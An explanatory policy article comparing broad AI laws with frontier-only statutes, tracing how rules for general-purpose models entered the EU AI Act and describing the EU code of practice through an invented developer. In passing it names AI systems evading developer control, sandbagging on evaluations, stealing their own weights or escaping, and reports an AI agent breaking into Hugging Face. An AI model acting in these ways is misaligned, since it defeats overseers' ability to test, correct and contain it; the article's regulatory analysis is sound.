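# Catastrophic-risk rules for AI: broad AI laws compared with frontier-only statutes

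## Two kinds of AI law and the case for each

Catastrophic-risk rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are legal duties meant to keep AI from contributing to very large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, a crippling cyberattack or a system escaping its developer's control. Some legislatures have put these rules in a broad law that also covers hiring software, chatbots or deepfakes. Others have passed a separate statute for the few companies that build the most capable models. Policy writers call the broad kind a horizontal law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) defines the horizontal approach as one comprehensive regulation for the many effects of AI, and the vertical approach as a different rule for each application or type of AI. The separate kind is a frontier-only statute, named after the industry's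 term "frontier" for the most advanced models at a given time. In Carnegie's terms, it is a very narrow vertical law.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the standard example of a horizontal law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices in the top level, including social scoring and, from December 2026, tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs or scores people for loans, are subject to extra duties. Chatbots are in the third level, which has disclosure rules, and most AI products are in the bottom level, which has no compulsory duties. The Act also has separate rules for the large models that many of these products are built on.

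California's SB 53 is a frontier-only statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The copy in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025), shows that the law requires developers of frontier models to publish information about those models and report dangerous incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face additional requirements. The law has no rules on hiring, credit or deepfakes. Its only provision on a separate subject sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

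A frontier provision is a rule about the most capable models, whether it appears in a horizontal law or a frontier-only statute. The EU has frontier provisions within a horizontal law, while California has them in a separate statute. Some horizontal laws, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024, have no frontier provisions.

### The basic terms

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, until its output improves. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training computation, or "compute", is the total number of these operations over the whole of training. FLOP is regularly confused, even in the specialist literature, with FLOPS, which means operations per second and measures speed.

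A compute threshold is the total amount of computation above which legal duties begin. SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later modifications along with the original training run. The EU sets the threshold for its strictest model rules at 10^25. Legislators use the number as a rough proxy for capability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no machine-learning research has found models above 10^26 to be especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of the figure mostly wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

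The developer builds a model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own business. The EU term for a developer is "provider." The European Commission's *Article 3* also applies that term to a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Horizontal laws usually put duties on both, while frontier-only statutes put none on the bank.

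Whether an AI system counts as "high-risk" depends on what people use it for, and hardly at all on how powerful it is. A simple program that ranks job applicants can qualify, while a frontier model that drafts poems may not. A law could therefore regulate every high-risk system in the country without covering a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

The US statutes use the term "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines in two parts that must both be met. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder,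 assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could get elsewhere in much the same form. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) shows that New York, Illinois and the drafters of a federal bill all adopted close variants.

The EU's nearest equivalent, "systemic risk", is looser and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products), including significant harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

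A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models used only inside the company. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains a few companion duties. Developers publish a model card with each release, describing the model's abilities, limits and safety test results. They report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to a public authority. Under some laws they also pay an independent auditor to check their practices.

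### The case for the horizontal law

A broad AI bill can attract supporters with different priorities, as Connecticut's SB 5 did when it passed the state House 131 to 17 in May 2026. According to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, it combined disclosure to job applicants, rules for companion chatbots, protection for employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and a training academy. The bill's author, state senator James Maroney, also included proposals from Governor Ned Lamont, such as a "sandbox" in which companies can test systems without fear of enforcement. Maroney said these negotiations had won over the governor's office. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026), he began his case for the bill with children and seniors. The whistleblower clause, the bill's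 frontier provision, probably passed with votes from legislators who supported the bill for other reasons.

Some researchers also wanted the broad law to cover the largest models. In April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its Act, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, with Alex Hanna, Timnit Gebru and others, published a brief with more than 50 signatories. They argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks, that the Act must not exempt it, and that a future-proof law has to apply across a spectrum of technologies. Hanna and Gebru are well-known critics of the preoccupation with AI catastrophe and would have been unlikely to support a statute about bioweapons and rogue models.

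O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan make the administrative argument for a horizontal law. They observe that the same concerns about transparency, robustness and accountability recur across AI's many uses, and one law lets a government concentrate limited resources on them. It also leaves fewer gaps where overstretched sector regulators have no capacity to think about AI. The European Commission's summary of its 2021 impact assessment lists a sectoral, "ad-hoc" approach among the options, but the Commission proposed a horizontal law.

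This argument rests on a comparison between one broad law and several separate ones. A government that would otherwise regulate only frontier models saves nothing by adding hiring tools to the regulator's work. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan also warn that the savings can disappear in practice, because the authorities that jointly enforce a horizontal law may interpret it differently or lack the staff to apply it.

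Frontier-only laws also leave out models below the threshold. The California legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need more legislation. Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier-only bill, in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critical of broad laws, give the best example. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Models in its family improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations does not measure.

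How much a broad AI law helps here depends on what legislators put in it. A list of high-risk uses covers a small model in a hiring tool, but it doesn't cover someone using the same model to plan an attack unless another rule is added. Lowering the threshold for frontier rules also has a drawback. The Center for Data Innovation accepts that too narrow a definition leaves risky systems outside the rules, but argues that a wide one dilutes rules designed for a small number of exceptional models.

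### The case for the frontier-only statute

The main argument for frontier-only laws is that fewer companies bear the cost of complying. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten companies build frontier systems in the United States, while laws about uses of AI reach far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a broad Texas bill from 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI in any decision with a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. On their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment for the post, because an algorithm decides who sees it. They concede that a court might reject such an absurd result, but a business would have to rely on the court to do so.

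Sponsors of frontier-only bills say much the same. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in July 2026. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that the bill would place no requirements on non-frontier companies.

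A law with a narrow subject is also shorter and has less in it to fight over. The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by the same two sponsors. Bullock counted 45 sections in that draft and singled out five as noteworthy for catastrophic risk. Others covered school curricula and labour-market data. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53's limited, transparency-first design with leaving room for experiment. Praise from a libertarian think tank is decent evidence that narrow laws provoke less resistance, but it also suggests that SB 53 does not demand very much.

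Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that governments have few people who understand frontier AI, and that every extra category of regulated company takes up some of their time. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible only for this field. Bullock argues for starting early because the federal government will have to do the hard regulatory work if AI has serious national security consequences within ten years, and it cannot build the expertise in months. But Bullock was arguing for a repaired version of the broad draft, which would have given a specialist federal centre $100 million a year. A legislature can set up a specialist regulator in either kind of law, so the narrow statute's only advantage here is that its regulator cannot be given other work, such as handling hiring complaints.

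The last argument for a frontier-only bill is that it cannot fail over a dispute about other AI rules. Maroney's first two attempts in Connecticut centred on discrimination by algorithms in employment, healthcare and housing. The state Senate passed both, but the House took up neither because the governor threatened a veto. Any frontier provision in those bills would have failed too. Brianna January, then a lobbyist for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told CT Mirror (2026) that even the slimmer SB 5 was "a Frankenstein approach". Her group wants light regulation of any kind, so her complaint is partly tactical, but CT Mirror also reported that some experts would prefer a law like New York's frontier-only RAISE Act. Representative Suhas Subramanyan backed the federal FRONTIER Act as imperfect but the sort of bill that "can actually pass this Congress".

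He may be right, although the bill was still in committee when King wrote in its favour. Narrow bills can also provoke disputes over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption was the most bitter dispute over the Great American AI Act, and King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that part of the draft. The FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause, though a smaller one. Narrow bills can attract alliances too. The broad draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), whereas the narrow bill's sponsors were advertising a "broad coalition" within a week, in Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*.

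### Four questions for each case

These arguments are predictions about what happens to bills and laws, so they can be tested, at least roughly, against the record. Four questions apply to every case.

1. Did the law pass? Supporters of both vehicles claim an advantage here, and they cannot both be right everywhere.
2. What frontier content survived? A broad bill can pass after its sponsors have traded away the rules on the largest models, and a frontier-only bill can pass after they have cut it down to disclosure.
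3. Who enforces it? The arguments about shared budgets and specialist regulators come to nothing if the responsible office has no staff or no power to impose penalties.
4. What happened when the legislature reopened it? O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan hold that a static horizontal law is unlikely to keep up with the technology, which means that legislators must amend it. Reopening a law for one purpose exposes every other provision to change, and a horizontal law has more provisions, with more people who would like to be rid of them.

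The answers can suggest causes but not prove them, because only three US states have enacted frontier-only statutes and the horizontal laws come from places as different as the EU, South Korea and Colorado. Governments also do not choose between the two kinds of law at random. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan think the better choice often depends on how nimble the legislature is and how well its sector regulators coordinate, and those traits also affect whether any law passes and whether anyone enforces it.

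The laws also differ in strength. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state frontier bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. In California, state senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier-only bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have created a duty to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms and let the attorney general sue for damages. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Because both bills were frontier-only, their scope cannot explain the different outcomes. Comparing bills from a legislature that tried more than once is more informative than counting successes and failures for each kind of law, and Connecticut, Colorado and the US Congress offer other such comparisons.

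## How rules for the largest models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament each adopted a position on it. From June 2023 the three institutions negotiated a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one after a dispute that threatened the whole Act.

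### A proposal about uses of AI

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) covered "specific uses of AI" and sorted them into the four levels of risk that the Act kept. Providers would have to put high-risk systems through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the legal requirements. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, traces this procedure to EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts.

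This procedure works best for a product with a known purpose, such as exam-scoring software. The developer of a large language model does not know what customers will do with it, so the model itself did not fit any of the four risk levels.

Member states noticed part of this gap before ChatGPT existed. On 17 May 2022 a Council working party discussed a French text on general-purpose AI systems, such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The makers of these systems might sell a component that someone else later put into a high-risk system, and the Council wanted to settle who was responsible. The position it adopted on 6 December 2022 did not apply the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems directly. DLA Piper's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains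 that a later implementing act (secondary legislation) would specify how the rules should apply, after a detailed impact assessment. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected even to this, complaining that broad regulation of general-purpose systems defied the logic of a risk-based law.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week earlier, too late to affect the Council's text. Parliament had not yet voted, and the position it adopted in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023), went much further. A new Article 28b placed duties directly on developers of "foundation models", defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). The definition had no size threshold, so a start-up's model could fall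 under the same article as GPT-4. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, thought that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the EU market at once had the draft been in force. Law firms tend to interpret new duties strictly, but Parliament's demands were clearly heavy.

### The dispute of November 2023

Trilogue negotiators moved towards a compromise with stricter rules for more powerful models. Then, at a Council working group on 9 November 2023, some governments objected to any regulation of foundation models. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Germany, France and Italy had changed their position under pressure from domestic AI companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) records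 that President Emmanuel Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as France's Mistral.

France, Germany and Italy set out their view in a "non-paper", an informal position paper that several news outlets obtained. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, Euractiv (2023) reported. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the codes would be mandatory only for companies that chose to sign them. The governments opposed statutory rules for foundation models as "untested norms", according to the German outlet Table.Media.

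According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three countries' main argument was that the AI Act regulates the application of AI and that the risks lie there, not in the technology. This argument does not address attackers who misuse a model, but it was consistent with the Commission's original proposal, which was entirely about uses of AI. The sponsor of a frontier-only bill would not have had to answer it in that form, because there would have been no broader law for the model rules to contradict.

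Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) warned that the change of position could jeopardise the entire Act. The Commission offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. On 28 November the Spanish Presidency of the Council sent governments a version that merged the two institutions' approaches and assured them that it contained "only very limited obligations" (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2023). The Presidency needed their agreement in time for a trilogue on 6 December. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept the risk tiers and, according to JD Supra's summary of the press releases, added rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

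The Presidency's draft is close enough to the enacted chapter for a comparison of the wording.

| | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Enacted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that triggers the strictest rules | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Systemic risk | Serious harm to products, capital, services and society, including national security and public health | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
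| Who must evaluate models | All providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, who must include adversarial testing |
| Source of the risks to assess | Sale or use of the model | Development, sale or use of the model |
| Effect of following an approved code | Presumption that the provider complies | A way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists |
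| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

Most of these changes made the chapter stricter, although the narrower evaluation duty was a concession. The change in the last row also favoured Parliament. The Presidency wanted implementing acts because they involve member states more, but it had told governments that it might have to concede some of them. Germany, France and Italy did not get self-regulation, but codes remained as a way to prove compliance.

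### The enacted chapter

Article 51 sets out two ways to classify a model as carrying systemic risk. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Presidency's draft defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the law presumes these capabilities once a model's training passes the compute threshold. The second is that the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria for this decision, listed in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the computation used for training, which the Commission can also estimate from cost, time or energy. The Commission can therefore designate a dangerous model below the threshold,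 which SB 53's fixed number does not allow. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities to request;
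- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The other two duties mostly serve authors and publishers, who had an interest in a law about generative AI. None of the four duties requires developers to make their models safer.

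Article 55 adds the catastrophic-risk rules, which apply to providers of models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. They must also track serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Finally, they must give each model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

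The duty to mitigate is the most important difference between Article 55 and SB 53's disclosure rules. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable or when a developer must withhold a model, and it does not mention bioweapons or rogue systems. By August 2026 the Commission was saying that the risks included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to The Brussels Times.

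Article 56 covers the codes of practice, which turn these short duties into specific measures. Providers may use a code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that its own method is adequate. Providers therefore have the same duties whether or not they sign a code, whereas under the three governments' plan the duties would have come from the code. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so its content can change without a new vote in Parliament.

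### Would the EU have passed a frontier law by itself?

The EU would probably not have agreed on a separate law for the largest models in 2023. The AI Act took nearly 32 months to get from proposal to political agreement. At that pace, a bill proposed by the Commission in December 2022, right after ChatGPT's release, would have reached agreement in August 2025. Lawmakers were also trying to finish the AI Act before the 2024 European elections.

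The Council's voting rules support the same conclusion. Governments can block a law if at least four of them, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, refuse to support it. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more ally. A separate frontier bill would have contained little that the three governments wanted. Blocking the chapter in the AI Act, however, meant endangering a law that the Council had already endorsed and that Parliament had backed with 499 votes, in a version that covered foundation models. In a letter of 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be a historic failure.

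Some evidence points the other way. The EU was passing other digital laws in the same period, including the Digital Markets Act, which binds only a small group of very large platforms, so a narrow law aimed at the biggest firms was clearly possible. But nearly all of those firms were foreign, whereas Berlin and Paris wanted to protect Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The Council's work in May 2022 also shows that interest in general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT, and the Presidency later wrote that both institutions seemed to share "the same concerns and objectives". But the Council's text adapted the high-risk rules to components, and would have made little sense outside the Act.

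Scholars and practitioners stress how separate the chapter is from the rest of the finished Act. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* describes it as a "parallel governance track". *Top 10 Impacts EU AI Act Obligations General Purpose Models* notes that the chapter regulates models while the rest of the Act regulates systems, and that the separation was deliberate. The chapter's legal design would therefore have allowed it to work as a law of its own, but the obstacle in 2023 was political. It is much harder to judge whether a separate bill could have passed a few years later.

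### What the host law gave the chapter, and what it cost

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a draft amendment to the Act, cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market. The 2021 proposal had the same basis. Its first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, gives the purpose as improving the internal market and stopping member states from restricting AI on their own. A separate frontier law could also have used Article 114, so adding the chapter to the Act gave only a modest advantage here. The chapter is also part of an EU regulation, which binds private companies directly and needs no national implementing laws, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. The Act also reaches providers outside the EU.

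The AI Act also borrowed from product safety law the power to restrict market access. Product safety authorities can order unsafe goods off the shelves. Similarly, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. For most developers, the threat of losing the European market probably matters more than any duty to publish a document.

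The AI Office came with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, though it is usually listed among the benefits of placing that chapter in a broader law. National authorities were to supervise AI systems, and the Council Presidency told governments that rules for general-purpose models would need a new, centralised form of enforcement. The broader law gave the office a place inside the Commission and a board of member states to advise it.

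The drawbacks of using product law start with definitions. EU product law begins to apply when a product is placed on the market, so the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. It is unclear how far the chapter covers a powerful model that a developer uses only internally, where it might still escape control or be stolen. Under the European Commission's FAQ, some internal use counts, such as processes essential to a service for third parties, but that does not obviously include a model doing the developer's own research. SB 53 addresses internal use explicitly.

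The Act also never defines "AI model", only "general-purpose AI model", as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that such gaps make it hard to divide duties between the company that provides a model and the one that builds a system from it. Some of this must be due to haste. In the text the Presidency circulated ten days before the deal, the definition of "downstream provider" was a placeholder, and several recitals were still missing.

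Negotiators left the hardest questions for later, including who becomes a provider by fine-tuning someone else's model. The Commission answered that question in guidelines it adopted on 18 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect two weeks later.

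## The EU code of practice and the Commission's guidelines

Article 55 of the AI Act is only a few sentences long and does not specify which tests a provider must run or how many days it has to report an incident. A developer could not plan a release from it alone, and a regulator would struggle to prove a violation. The EU added the detail in two non-legislative documents. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission wrote guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover.

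### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office started the process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society groups, rights holders and national governments. The experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

Nine of the thirteen put their names to the safety and security chapter. Its chairs were Matthias Samwald; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the Article 53 duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

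The European Commission published the experts' first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The experts received 354 written submissions on it, the Commission reports, and wrote a second draft and then a third, which came out in March 2025. The AI Office had expected to present the final version in April, but the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

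Model developers had better access than most participants. The European Commission invited them to special workshops with the chairs at each stage, in addition to the plenary sessions open to everyone. It defended this by saying the code was addressed mainly to developers, and promised to share the workshop minutes with the other participants.

The experts drafting the code were adding detail to a law from the previous Commission's term while the new Commission was trying to simplify EU rules (European Parliament's research service, EPRS, 2025). Several industries asked for a pause. In July 2025 the Commission refused to move the Act's legal deadlines, but it was willing to discuss when the code would apply and suggested the end of 2025.

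### One model, from training to release

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments. The example of an invented company, Talvik, shows how they fit together. It has signed the code and plans to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold.

Talvik must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. It then has four weeks to approve a safety and security framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. Talvik therefore needs a framework about six weeks after it commits to a training run of this size. The framework must set out how Talvik will assess and reduce risks, when during training it will run quick tests, and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. Talvik must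 send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The framework must also assign responsibility for these risks within the company. Talvik can satisfy the code by having a board committee oversee the work, the head of research manage the risks that research creates, and an executive with no part in research or product development monitor how well those risks are managed.

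**The risks.** Four risks are compulsory for every signatory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes much easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

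The first three resemble the causes in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the California law has no counterpart to the fourth. Talvik must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, Talvik writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

Talvik must define risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, Talvik might decide that a tier 1 model helps no more than a textbook, a tier 2 model saves a trained biologist months of work, and a tier 3 model can guide a novice to a working pathogen. It might commit to adding safeguards at tier 2 and not releasing the model at tier 3. The code leaves these levels to Talvik, which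 must justify to the AI Office why they keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

Before release, Talvik must run state-of-the-art evaluations that draw out everything the model can do. Its testers should put in at least as much effort as the criminals in its scenarios would. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

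Talvik must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially or operationally. It can skip this step if its new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The comparison can also be with a model released before the code came out, if Talvik knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A second exception applies if Talvik searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. A company could abuse this exception by advertising narrowly, but it must explain in its report to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator.

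Suppose the tests put the model at tier 2 for biology. Talvik may not proceed until it has judged the risk acceptable. It adds filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits early access to vetted customers, and checks whether attackers can get around these measures. It then identifies, analyses and judges the risks again. If the result is still unacceptable, Talvik must hold the model back or restrict its release. This requirement is the code's most important addition to Article 55, which has no explicit rule of this kind.

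**Security.** Talvik must protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own staff and by the model itself. It must plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It has to plan for a state intelligence service only if it expects one to target it. The annex lists specific measures, such as 256-bit encryption of stored weights and a review at least every six months of who can access them. Talvik may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

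Talvik must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would fail. It includes the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim report immediately. Talvik does not need the office's approval to release the model.

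The public learns less, because Talvik has to publish summaries of its framework and its report only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

After release, Talvik monitors how people use the model and gives outside researchers free access to test it. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. If the model remains among its most capable, Talvik updates the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

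The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. It runs from when Talvik learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

| Harm to which the model led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model's own escape | 5 days |
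| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Talvik then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A serious breach of that sort would fall under the five-day deadline.

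### What signing means, and who signed

Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For companies that sign, the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Signatories also got a lenient first year, in which the AI Office treated those that had not fully complied as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

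Samwald and colleagues write in the code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. A company that does not sign and relies instead on what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means" can't know in advance whether the Commission will accept them.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Aleph Alpha, whose interests Germany had tried to protect in 2023, also signed. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter matters only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer was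 on the list.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal in July 2025, and Meta was still not on the list of signatories more than a year later. Its position on codes in general has softened. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. In November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent (Κωστάκη, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). If the model behind Muse carries systemic risk, Meta will have to satisfy the AI Office without relying on the code.

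### The guidelines: who is a provider

The code describes what providers should do but does not settle who counts as a provider. The European Commission addressed that question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), after a month of public consultation that spring.

As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. According to PPC Land, the Commission's examples are models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. A model above the 10^23 threshold may still fall outside the rules if it does only one narrow thing.

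When several organisations build a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Identifying the provider is harder when the supply chain crosses borders. If a Canadian company offers a model only outside Europe and a French firm builds it into an app for French customers, the Canadian company is the provider unless it has explicitly ruled out use in the EU. In that case, the French firm is the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

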